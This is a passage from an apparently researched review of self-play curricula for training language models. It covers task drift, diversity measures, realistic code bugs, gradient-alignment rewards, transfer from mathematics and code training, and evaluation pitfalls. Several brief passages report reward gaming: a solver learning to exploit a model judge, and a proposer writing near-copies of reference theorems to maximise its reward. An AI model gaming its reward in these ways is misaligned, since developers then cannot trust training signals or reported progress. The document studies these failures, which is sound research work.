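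Larger gradients did not mean that the model was learning more. Programming had some of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic had the smallest gains of the three mathematics tasks after the first half of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled large-gradient tasks more often, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the four-task mix and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the mathematics mix, although one of the smaller models improved slightly on mathematics. Neither success rates nor the length of prompts and answers explained why some tasks had such large gradients.

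This shows that a mix can have unbalanced effects even when the task counts look equal. It doesn't show that checkable subjects crowd out judged ones, because every task had a check. The imbalance may also do only limited harm. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports only small interference between mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and agent tasks, and finds that reasoning-heavy subjects help one another.

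Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did include a judged subject in *Omni-Thinker*. They trained one model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and creative writing, using a model judge to compare pieces of writing. They measured how training on each subject affected accuracy on the others and used those measurements to predict the best training order: programming, mathematics, general knowledge, then writing. They predicted that the exact reverse would be the worst. Training on one subject at a time gave results 6.2% better than mixing them all.

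Coming last doesn't reduce writing's share, because the training works through all the data for every subject. But in a loop that could run out of budget, the last subject would be the first to lose training time. Li and colleagues also made the general knowledge questions multiple choice, with plausible wrong answers, so that a program could check the model's choice. They found that this gave steadier improvement than asking for open-ended answers.

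### Curricula that follow progress

Another approach is to adjust how much training each subject gets according to the model's progress. The Self-Evolving Curriculum of Chen and colleagues favours categories in which the model succeeds about half the time. One run used nine categories, made up of number, logic and pattern puzzles at three levels of difficulty each. On puzzles harder than any in training, the model solved 31.2% of the logic puzzles, compared with 25.4% after random selection, and 32.7% of the pattern puzzles, compared with 25.1%. With random selection, its performance on hard number puzzles collapsed partway through training.

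Chen and colleagues use the size of the advantage (how far each answer's reward is from the average) as a stand-in for the size of the gradient. Wu and colleagues found that this works within a task but fails between tasks. An adaptive curriculum might therefore set the difficulty of arithmetic problems well but still include too much or too little arithmetic.

Other curricula select tasks based on changes in the success rate. *OMNI* (2023) trains agents in simulated environments and mostly samples tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently changed. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) chooses among difficulty levels by how much accuracy improves on validation questions.

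These two approaches would respond to a bad judge in opposite ways. A judge that passes half of all answers at random would give its subject the Self-Evolving Curriculum's top score, while a curriculum based on change would register no progress and mostly avoid the subject. If the solver learned to exploit the judge, as in the experiment on grade-school mathematics described earlier, its pass rate would rise. The rise in that experiment would cut the Self-Evolving Curriculum's signal from 0.90 to 0.48, but a curriculum based on change would count it as learning and assign more of the same tasks. Measuring accuracy on separate validation questions would avoid this mistake, but it requires known answers, which judged subjects don't have.

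### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would let one proposer choose among subjects such as programming, arithmetic, short-answer history, essay criticism and the assessment of research proposals. A separate classifier would label each task by subject, and people would check a sample of the labels, so that a question about how many paragraphs an essay has would not count as essay criticism.

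The test would also have to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the grading method. Some runs could grade arithmetic with a verifier, and others could use a model judge and hide the answers from the loop. If the proposer moved away from arithmetic only when a judge graded it, the cause would be the grading method rather than the subject.

The experimenters could then vary three things:

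- whether a gate rejects tasks that a program can't check
- whether the judge is as accurate as possible, wrong 30% of the time or no better than a coin toss
- whether the algorithm compares each proposal with all others or only with those in the same subject

That makes 12 combinations, or 36 runs with three random seeds for each. Judge accuracy on essays would have to be measured as agreement with a panel of people. Random errors are easy to add by flipping verdicts, but some extra runs should use a consistent error, such as a bonus for length, that the solver could learn to exploit. Yu and colleagues tested nine real judges on 150 examples designed to expose biases about length, formatting and tone. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a scoring guide and from 64% to 84% with one.

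Experimenters should record each subject's share of the proposals, the accepted tasks and the total gradient size, since these can change independently. They should do this throughout training, because Liu and colleagues found that the amount a model could learn from self-generated coding tasks varied substantially from one iteration to the next. It would help to include two controls, an untrained proposer with the same prompt and a proposer whose rewards are shuffled between subjects. The test should also use several base models, because when Yu and colleagues asked different models for 1,000 queries each without giving examples, the models produced markedly different mixes before any self-play training.

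People would grade the solver's criticism of essays and its assessments of proposals at several points in training, without knowing which run or stage each came from. Each subject's share of the tasks alone wouldn't show whether the solver had become better or worse at either.

The arguments from incentives make different predictions for different runs, assuming that all proposals compete with one another:

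| Gate | Judge | Expected share of judged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| On | Accurate | Falls |
| Off | Accurate | Stays about the same if the tasks are equally difficult |
| Off | Often wrong at random | Rises once the checkable tasks become easy |
| On | Often wrong at random | Depends on how many judged tasks pass the gate |

These shifts should largely disappear in the runs that compare proposals only within each subject. A fall in judged tasks even with an accurate judge and no gate would point to another cause. One possible cause, suggested by Yu and colleagues, is that a proposer without outside correction favours clean, familiar tasks like those in its original training data and neglects harder material such as subtle metaphors.

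## Do the tasks narrow or lose realism within a checkable subject?

Task drift is easier to study than subject drift because researchers can compare the questions a proposer writes early in training with those it writes later. Most of the evidence comes from R-Zero and suggests that the questions become less varied. A study of programming bugs found another problem, which is that tasks can pass the check without resembling anything a programmer would meet.

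*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's penalty for similar questions shrank over training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied, but other measures of repetition rose. The paper calls this a "diversity illusion". The penalty compares questions only within a single batch, so the proposer can reuse questions from earlier rounds of training. It also compares only wording, so it misses that the same pair of equations solves a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles.

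### How many kinds of question are there?

To compare skills instead of wording, Li and colleagues had a model translate each question into a short Python function that solves it, with neutral variable names in place of apples or rabbits. A second model turned each function into an embedding (a list of numbers), and they treated similar embeddings as similar skills. GPT-4o also compared each new question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

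These percentages are high partly because the judge was told to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same core method, such as modular arithmetic, and to lean toward "duplicate" when in doubt. Some of the rise may also occur because the stock of earlier questions grows every round, which makes a close match easier to find even if the proposer doesn't change.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, instead grouped about 12,500 competition problems into 128 clusters by meaning and assigned each generated question to the nearest cluster. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 clusters, and R-Zero's into 65. A single cluster held 951 of R-Zero's questions, almost two-fifths of the sample and nearly 50 times the average per cluster. Many were versions of one problem: find the smallest n for which 1 + x + … + xⁿ is divisible by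 x² + x + 1, or by x⁴ + 1, or by x³ + x² + x + 1. The answers are 2, 7 and 3, and all three follow from the same observation about roots of unity.

The number of clusters in use doesn't measure how evenly the questions are spread among them. Mishra's entropy figures give an effective number of clusters (the number of equally common clusters that would have the same entropy) of about 31 for the untrained model and 13 for R-Zero.

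The Vendi score applies the same idea without clusters. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of questions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The eigenvalues of that table, rescaled to add up to 1, are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

A set of 100 identical questions scores 1, and a set of 100 unrelated questions scores 100. Fifty copies each of two unrelated questions score 2. Partly similar questions score in between. For example, two questions with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. The score depends on the embedding model and the sample size, so scores from different studies aren't comparable.

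*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* used this score to track R-Zero over five rounds. With an 8-billion-parameter proposer, the pooled questions scored 40.0 after the first round and 42.2 after the fifth, so the last four rounds added the equivalent of about two kinds of question. Measures based on wording stayed flat throughout and did not reveal the problem.

Most of the change came between the first and second rounds, when the questions also became much easier. Average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 0.71 to 0.92. In this version of R-Zero, a question with agreement above 0.7 earns the proposer no reward, and by the fifth round only 6.4% of the questions fell in the rewarded range. It is therefore hard to explain the narrowing as the proposer repeating a formula that earns reward. A policy can lose variety under reinforcement learning without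 getting better at earning its reward.

### Three ways to keep questions varied

Li and colleagues' system stores the embeddings of earlier questions and reduces the proposer's reward when a new question is too close to any one of them or to the collection as a whole. Old material also makes up 30% of the solver's training set. Under this system, the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%, even though the number of earlier questions was growing.

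Mishra's system, Prism, pays more for questions in neglected clusters. It multiplies the reward for suitable difficulty by

1 + 5 exp(−n/m)

where n is a running count of questions in the cluster and m is the average count across clusters. A question in an unused cluster earns 6 times the basic reward, and one in an average cluster earns about 2.8 times. In a cluster as crowded as R-Zero's largest, the bonus disappears. Prism also starts each round's proposer from the latest solver instead of the previous proposer. Its questions covered 107 clusters, or about 56 in effective terms.

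Vocabulary dropout makes a random 15% or 25% of the model's tokens unavailable to the proposer in each batch, except those the answer format needs. The proposer can't settle on a fixed phrase because some of its tokens may be unavailable in the next batch. With 25% of tokens removed, the 8-billion-parameter proposer's pooled Vendi score reached 57.2 after five rounds.

All three methods improved on R-Zero's average mathematics scores, at least in their best settings. The studies use different benchmarks and test procedures, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

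| Remedy | Model size | R-Zero | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 4 billion | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 8 billion | 53.1 | 56.5 |
| Prism, four rounds | 4 billion | 49.9 | 52.5 |
| Dropout of 15%, five rounds | 4 billion | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| Dropout of 25%, five rounds | 8 billion | 39.4 | 43.8 |

The largest gap, in the first row, is mostly due to R-Zero getting worse. Its average was 49.1 after three rounds and then fell almost to the untrained model's 42.6. In the vocabulary dropout experiments, R-Zero also ran for five rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model and finished 8 points above the untrained model. A narrow curriculum evidently doesn't always undo the solver's early gains.

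Prism's gains are harder to interpret. Mishra describes the R-Zero baseline as a new run, but five of its seven scores match those listed by Li and colleagues to two decimal places. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Prism scored 81.0 and R-Zero 79.6, a difference of seven problems. Prism fell below R-Zero on that benchmark when Mishra replaced the 5 in the formula with 1 or 8. The gain in coverage is much larger, but Mishra acknowledges that Prism uses the same embeddings to measure coverage and to compute the reward.

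At 8 billion parameters, more than four-fifths of the gain from dropout comes from three competition sets totaling only 100 questions, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly. Removing 25% of the vocabulary also lowered the smaller model's score, to 36.5. A separate test gives better evidence that varied questions help. The researchers took the final questions from both 8-billion-parameter runs, kept only those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the more varied questions averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the other.

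### Harder questions or broken ones?

A solve rate can fall because the problems are better, because they are more cluttered, or because they no longer have answers. Li and colleagues tested their solvers on 200 questions from each round, and the untrained model's success rate fell from 47.5% on first-round questions to 39.0% on fifth-round ones. They also print a series of number-theory questions, one from each round, to show how self-play produces more sophisticated problems.

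The first question in the series is to find the smallest n such that n² has exactly twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a perfect square has an odd number of divisors. In the fifth, a number n is "super-divisible" if a certain quantity leaves a prime remainder when divided by every divisor of n. No number is super-divisible, because 1 divides every number and leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime. The fifth question looks more advanced than the first, but neither has an answer. R-Zero would still label both with the solver's most common answer.

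Wrong answers are common even for questions that make sense. In the vocabulary dropout experiments, GPT-4.1-mini solved the generated problems independently to check the answers given by the 8-billion-parameter proposer. Without dropout, the share of problems with correct answers fell from 81.4% in the first round to 38.0% in the fifth. With a quarter of the vocabulary removed, it fell from 61.8% to 32.4%, so the extra variety came with more wrong answers. Among the final questions that were neither too easy nor too hard, dropout still left about twice as many with correct answers (325 compared with 163), because so many more questions fell in that range.

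Giving the proposer access to the true answers can speed up collapse rather than prevent it when the solver's own reward is ungrounded, meaning that it doesn't depend on those answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found this by comparing seven configurations of a self-play loop on two tasks, with the gate on and off.

This could happen if, for example, the solver gets a question right once in eight attempts and gives the same wrong answer the other seven times. With the true answers, Absolute Zero's formula would give the proposer the maximum reward of 0.875. A reward that peaks at 50% agreement would give it only 0.25, because the solver's answers mostly agree. Using the true answers to reward the proposer thus leads it to questions on which the solver is consistently wrong. If the solver then trains on its majority answer, it reinforces the mistake, so giving the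 proposer the true answers helps only if the solver's reward can use them too.

### Starting from real examples

Some of the narrowness is present before self-play begins. When Yu and colleagues had models write queries without examples, even the two most varied models had Vendi scores of only about 11 to 12, meaning their output contained the equivalent of 11 to 12 distinct kinds of query. Seeding the prompts with existing tasks from a whole dataset raised the score to 29.1.

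Using seed examples partly abandons the aim of training without human data, and some of the added variety comes from the dataset itself. Seeds also set the starting point without controlling how the reward shapes the tasks afterwards. Controlling that requires keeping real examples involved during training, as the work on programming bugs does.

### Bugs that fail the tests but aren't realistic

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model both to create bugs and to fix them. As generator, the model edits a correct program. The edited program counts as a valid bug if it still runs but fails at least one unit test. As fixer, the model then makes four repair attempts. The generator gets the full reward if an intermediate share of these attempts succeed and loses points if all or none do.

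The tests show whether a program is broken and whether a repair works, but not whether anyone would make that mistake. A huge number of edits will break a program, and few resemble the errors that people or coding assistants make. Choi and colleagues found that the generator drifted toward these odd edits. As training went on, the fixer got better at repairing the generator's bugs, but its success on realistic bugs rose and then fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had written or edited.

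One benchmark keeps the programming tasks and tests the same and changes only the origin of the bug. In a task that involves plotting a statistic, the human annotator's version specifies ten components when the data has only one. The version a person made by editing a model's draft plots the wrong quantity, and the versions from two unaided models add up the data along the wrong axis.

Their remedy, anchoring, uses 900 reference bugs drawn equally from the four sources. The generator gets a bonus if its edit is closer to the reference edits, as measured by a code-embedding model, than its recent edits were on average. The fixer also trains directly on some of the reference bugs. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed and includes two further runs, one with reference bugs only from people and one with reference bugs only from models.

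| Origin of the bug | Self-play | Anchored, all sources | Anchored, human bugs | Anchored, model bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person editing a correct program | 63.7 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.4 |
| Person editing a model's faulty draft | 31.5 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's own error | 8.7 | 21.3 | 11.8 | 13.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b's own error | 12.6 | 21.3 | 11.0 | 17.3 |
| Average | 29.1 | 36.1 | 32.0 | 34.4 |

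(The paper prints the last two averages the other way round, but the scores by source give the order shown here.)

Anchoring helped least on bugs that people had put into correct programs, where the worry about realism was greatest. The gain there was 1.3 points, or about two of the 127 test tasks. Most of the improvement was on errors made by models. The untrained model averaged 25.8, and the reported scores imply that plain self-play beat it by about 3 points on the two human sources combined. This fits with the decline during training if the comparison used a version of the model from before the worst of the decline, and Choi and colleagues did choose versions using separate validation tasks. A developer who keeps checking against real bugs can therefore stop training in time, but one who looks only at the loop's own tasks would see steady progress.

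The two parts of the remedy work much better together. Adding reference bugs to the fixer's training alone raised the average from 29.1 to 29.5, the similarity bonus alone raised it to 30.9, and the two together raised it to 36.1. As few as 50 reference bugs brought some improvement. The choice of references also affects what the model gets better at. Human bugs gave the best score on the first row but did little for model errors.

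### Rewarding tasks for their effect on the solver

A task's resemblance to a reference problem is only an indirect sign that it is worth training on. *CompassPlay* more directly estimates whether practice on a proposed task would also improve the solver on a reference set. Training a copy of the solver on each task would measure this but take a lot of compute, so *CompassPlay* approximates it in four steps using gradient alignment.

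1. Take the reference problems and their correct solutions, and calculate the solver's loss, which is lower when the model gives those solutions a higher probability. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, g_ref, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Do the same for the proposed task and a verified solution to it. Call this gradient g.
3. Imagine one small training step on the proposed task, which changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the step size. To a first approximation, the loss on the reference problems falls by η(g · g_ref), so the step helps if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction.
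4. Divide g · g_ref by the lengths of both gradients. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, from −1 to 1, and this is the proposer's reward.

The division in the last step stops a task from earning a high reward merely because its gradient is large. For example, suppose a model has two weights and g_ref = (1, 0), and that the gradient is (0.8, 0.6) for task A and (3, 4) for task B. The product in step 3 is 0.8 for A and 3 for B, so without the division B would earn the higher reward, although most of its effect is on the other weight. Dividing gives the cosines, which are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. This matters because a large gradient need not mean much learning, as Wu and colleagues found with mixed tasks. In CompassPlay's single-run comparison, the cosine reward beat the undivided product by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics.

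Only tasks that the solver sometimes passes and sometimes fails can earn this reward. The method changes which tasks the solver practises but not how it learns from them.

In the coding experiments, the solver practised only on Python tasks, but the reference set was 32 competition mathematics problems. CompassPlay averaged 58.4% on coding, compared with 56.9% for Absolute Zero's reward, and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 47.7%. The mathematics result is less certain because it varied by nearly 3 points between the three runs. Absolute Zero's reward did not use the mathematics problems, so part of CompassPlay's advantage may come from having a target at all. Absolute Zero's trained proposer did no better on mathematics than one run that trained only the solver, which reached 48.0%.

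A second experiment, on proofs in Lean, shows how a reference can make the tasks narrower. The proposer saw a theorem the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, with the original theorem's proof as the reference. The easiest way to match that proof's gradient was to write the same theorem again. By the 75th iteration, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Under a reward based on difficulty alone, the share had fallen below 1% by the 40th iteration.

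The remedy was to multiply the reward by 1 minus the token overlap between the new theorem and the original, so an exact copy earns nothing. With this change, CompassPlay proved as many target theorems as training with the difficulty reward did, in 40% less computing time. The coding experiments avoided this issue because the proposer never saw the reference problems.

### From kinds of question to whole subjects

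In all of these experiments, the same method checked every task, so differences in how easy tasks are to check can't explain why R-Zero wrote so many polynomial questions. A proposer with a choice of subjects might similarly end up writing mostly code, or just as easily mostly essays, because of what the model already tends to write or what the first few updates happened to favour. A shift towards code therefore wouldn't by itself show that the verifier was the cause.

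The remedies for narrowing might not protect judged subjects either. In the earlier toy model, only one essay task in nine passes the gate. If arithmetic and essays are treated as two clusters and arithmetic has taken over almost completely, Prism's bonus would multiply the reward for an accepted essay task by 6 and for an arithmetic task by about 1.7. The average reward would then be 0.30 for essays and 0.75 for arithmetic, so arithmetic would keep its lead. Essays would recover only if the gate accepted more than about 28% of them, because a bonus that multiplies the reward does nothing for a rejected task.

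R-Diverse recognises a repeated skill by translating each question into a program, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work in domains that are hard to formalise. Nobody can write a short Python function that criticises an essay, so a loop that mixed essay questions with checkable tasks would need another way to tell whether two essay questions call for the same skill.

Gradient alignment may be easier to extend. The reference problems need good written solutions, but no program has to grade them, so expert criticisms of essays could in principle replace the 32 mathematics problems. The proposed tasks would still need verified solutions and could remain coding exercises, selected because they push the solver toward better criticism. This reward would achieve little if no coding exercise improves a model's criticism of essays.

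## Do gains from mathematics and code carry over to other tasks with right answers?

Drift toward easily checked tasks does little damage if practice on them also improves everything else. Suppose a curriculum is split between code and one other subject, and each unit of training adds 1 point of skill in its own subject and t points in the other. If code's share grows from 50% to 90%, the gain in the other subject goes from 0.5 + 0.5t to 0.1 + 0.9t. At t = 1, the drift doesn't change this gain. At t = 0.5, the gain falls from 0.75 to 0.55, and at t = 0 it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If practice on one subject harms the other, with t = −0.2, a gain of 0.4 becomes a loss of 0.08.

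Most of the evidence on transfer concerns new tasks that also have right answers. Transfer to these tasks should be easier than transfer to judged tasks, so weak transfer here would suggest weak transfer to judged tasks too.

### An index of transfer

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 publicly available models that other developers had trained to reason, all of them strong at mathematics. They used three groups of four benchmarks:

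- mathematics, from school competitions to olympiads
- other reasoning: programming, graduate-level science, planning, and exams for healthcare specialists
- "non-reasoning": questions about a passage, following instructions, spotting false statements, and common sense about time

For each group they averaged the relative gain over the model's starting point, which is (new score − old score) / old score. The Transferability Index is then

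TI = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A model that goes from 50 to 75 in mathematics and from 40 to 44 on other tasks has relative gains of 0.5 and 0.1, so its index is 20. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at the other tasks.

The models differed more by training method than by size or family. Huan and colleagues list nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked solutions, and all nine have a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, from −3.1 to −166.3. Of the six trained by reinforcement learning, five have a positive index, and the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, has an index of −6.8.

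### The same problems, practised or imitated

Those models also differ in their training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained three copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer. The other two were trained to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, written after a long stretch of "thinking" for one copy and without it for the other.

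| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitation, with thinking | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, without thinking | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |

(The "other reasoning" averages here come from the individual scores. The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning and 45.2 for the last row, and neither matches its own figures.)

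Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also raised the programming score from 29.7 to 40.6, while both kinds of imitation lowered it. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, whereas imitation trains it to reproduce text another model wrote. On instruction-following prompts, the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's word choices changed, was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation without thinking.

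One prompt asks the model to repeat the request word for word, then write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The model trained by reinforcement learning repeated the request and wrote a serviceable email but left out the brackets. A model trained by imitation produced thousands of tokens of back-and-forth about the instructions.

This is fairly good news for self-generated curricula, which mostly train their solvers by reinforcement learning on the solvers' own answers. But people curated these 47,000 problems and the answers were reliable, while R-Zero's solver learns from majority votes, which become less accurate during training.

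The index needs care because it divides each gain by the old score and then by the gain in mathematics. On ACPBench, the planning benchmark, the base model scored only 10.7 and the reinforcement-trained model scored 65.4. That jump accounts for 87% of the relative gain in "other reasoning". A score of 10.7 is well below chance on questions with four options, so the base model may have failed to give its answers in the expected form. A later study measured the same base model at 54.3. With that starting score, the index for other reasoning would be about 14 instead of the paper's 79.6. The non-reasoning index also depends heavily on one benchmark. It is 29.3, but falls to about 5 without CoQA, the benchmark of questions about a passage.

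The highest index in the controlled comparison, 741.5, belongs to the copy that imitated solutions without thinking. That copy got worse at programming and at the healthcare exams, but dividing by its very small gain in mathematics made its improvement in planning look enormous.

The label "non-reasoning" can also mislead, because programs score all twelve benchmarks and none is a judged task. In the resignation example, a program can check for the angle brackets but not whether the letter's tone is right. The study therefore shows transfer from some checkable tasks to others. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that gains from a verifier carry over less well to open-ended work.

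### The same mathematics, different models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on nearly the same mathematics problems, then tested both on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. On eight of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse. The table shows some of the larger changes.

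| Task | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
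| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Gemma and Qwen differ in more than their model family, which limits the comparison. Gemma had already learned to follow instructions before this training, while Qwen was a base model. Gemma also gained only about 2 points in mathematics on average, compared with Qwen's 12, so it had less improvement to carry over. The result still rules out a general rule that practice in mathematics helps with tasks such as planning.

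The Qwen half of the study is also a partial check on Huan and colleagues, since it uses the same base model and almost the same data. On the earlier study's four non-reasoning benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues also find that the average rises after training, from 41.0 to 51.5, but all of the rise comes from CoQA. The other three average 50.7 both before and after, because a gain in common sense about time cancels losses in following instructions and spotting false statements. Scores for following instructions and spotting false statements both rose in the earlier study.

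Some of the losses come from new habits rather than lost knowledge. One ToolUse prompt is a request for five facts about axolotls, and the correct response is a single, properly formatted call to a search tool. The base model made that call and stopped. After training in mathematics, the model made the same call, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call several times, so the grader marked it wrong. Long, self-directed working helps on competition problems, but it made the model fail this task.

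Adding 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics training improved Qwen's performance well beyond programming. Its competitive programming score rose to 30.2, compared with 23.6 after mathematics alone. Its scores for common sense about time and for questions about a passage rose even more, to 71.7 and 61.1. But its ToolUse and instruction-following scores fell a little further, so adding a second checkable subject can bring broad gains without reversing all the losses from the first.

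### How practice changes the choice of strategy

To look for an explanation, Cheng and colleagues compared how the Qwen model solved problems before and after training. They collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions and had another language model group the answers by strategy. Trying every case and simplifying an equation would count as different strategies, but a change of notation alone would not. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest drop in programming. On one programming question, the model used three methods across its 16 answers before training and only one after.

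After training, methods missing from the earlier sample also appeared in 12.7% of the answers. Some were probably just rare and might have appeared in a second sample from the base model.

To explain transfer, Cheng and colleagues treat an answer as two steps, in which the model picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Practice on a problem makes the strategies that work there more likely. The change spreads to a new problem according to the overlap between the two, meaning how similarly the model represents them. Let p(z) be the original chance of choosing strategy z on the new problem. Let rᵢ(z) be the factor by which training changed the chance of z on training problem i, and let cᵢ be the overlap. The new chance of z is proportional to

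p(z) × r₁(z)^c₁ × r₂(z)^c₂ × …

The theorem applies when training runs to completion with a vanishing penalty for departing from the original model. The model then keeps only the strategies with the most support from the training problems, each weighted by its overlap. It uses these strategies in the same proportions to one another as before training.

For example, suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of using strategy A, 50% for B and 20% for C, and always succeeds if it picks a strategy that works. Training rewards A and C equally and doesn't reward B, so B's share falls to zero. A and C started with 50% between them, so their shares double to 60% and 40%.

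| The new task can be solved with | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 30% | 60% |
| B only | 50% | 0% |
| C only | 20% | 40% |
| A or B | 80% | 60% |

The same training therefore improves performance on one task and ruins it on another, without teaching the model a new strategy or changing how well it carries out the strategies it already has. A second model that started with different preferences, or treated a different set of problems as similar, could show the reverse pattern. This explanation fits the contrast between Qwen and Gemma, although Cheng and colleagues didn't measure the overlaps that would confirm it.

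The effect is smaller before training reaches that limit. Suppose that B has fallen from 50% to 20% on the training problem, with A at 48% and C at 32%. If the new task starts from the same shares and has an overlap of 0.5, the formula takes the square root of each factor. On the new task, B falls only to 33%, while A rises to 40% and C to 27%.

Real training can produce a zero like the one in the table, at least on single problems. The base model solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but in none of 1,024 after training on mathematics and programming. Losses across a whole benchmark can be much smaller. Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, then drew 1,024 answers per problem on MATH-500. The share of problems with at least one right answer fell only from 97.8% to 96.6%. On a planning puzzle that the base model could rarely solve, the share rose from 34% to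 51%, presumably because training made a rare but useful strategy more common. The proof also assumes that the model's representation of problems stays frozen. The limit is also sensitive to small changes. With equal overlaps, C would vanish too if A worked on just one more training problem.

If the gate in a self-generated curriculum rejects every task on which a particular strategy is the right approach, nothing in training protects that strategy. Even within mathematics, a proposer that writes hundreds of variants of one polynomial problem would support few strategies.

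### How far can the scores be trusted?

A verifier that rewards only right answers never rewards "I don't know", so training with one may make a model less likely to say it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models on a test of factual knowledge. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reinforcement-trained reasoning model of the same size left 63. On the questions that both attempted, the general-purpose model was right 17.4% of the time and the reasoning model 17.1%. A benchmark that counts only right answers would credit the reasoning model for its lucky guesses without penalizing its wrong ones.

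Leaving few questions unanswered isn't unique to models trained with reinforcement learning, since a model trained by imitation left only 76 unanswered. Attempting more questions also doesn't always lower accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 attempted far more questions than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, and was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% compared with 27.5%).

A second problem is that developers often test models under different conditions. Tu and colleagues re-ran several published models with the same number of attempts and the same checker. On AIME 2024, a 30-question competition, Open-RS3-1.5B's score fell from the published 46.7 to 30.9, while DAPO-Qwen-32B's rose from 50.0 to 51.6. They also found that on a test this small, the random seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points. Gemma gained 2.5 and 4.4 points on the two AIME sets, so its mathematics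 may not have improved much, although averaging 32 answers per question makes those scores steadier than a single run.

The two transfer studies report very different scores after similar training on the same base model. Huan and colleagues report 55.7 on AIME 2024, while Cheng and colleagues report 33.1, despite training for 200 steps instead of 140. Since the scores differ by over 20 points in the trained subject, a 5-point change in an untrained one deserves little weight until someone repeats it.

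The third problem is contamination, where the test questions appear in a model's original training data. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of a problem and checked whether they could still produce the final answer. Qwen3-14B-Base, the model in both transfer studies, did so for 58.2% of MATH-500 and for none of AIME 2025, which is newer. Part of that gap must come from difficulty, since the base model solves few AIME problems even when given the full text. Still, a model that can answer more than half of a test from partial questions has probably memorized some of them. The rise on AIME 2025, from 9.3 to 38.0 in the first study and from 14.0 to 25.2 in the second, is therefore better evidence than MATH-500 scores that the mathematics training worked.

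Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for such studies:

- the same number of attempts for the original and the trained model, with at least three random seeds
- the rate of unanswered questions and the accuracy of the model's stated confidence, alongside its score, plus a test of any model judge's robustness
- a screen for contamination, and at least one benchmark that passes it

### Some subjects teach more than others

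Contamination may also explain why mathematics looks so easy to improve. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training a smaller Qwen model on any one of four domains raised its MATH-500 score by about 20 points. The model's logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless it trained on logic or puzzles, and its science results fell in between. The paper interprets the mathematics gains as a sign that mathematical reasoning transfers well. But because training on very different domains produced similar gains, it may have brought out something the model could already do, such as finishing its working and stating an answer clearly.

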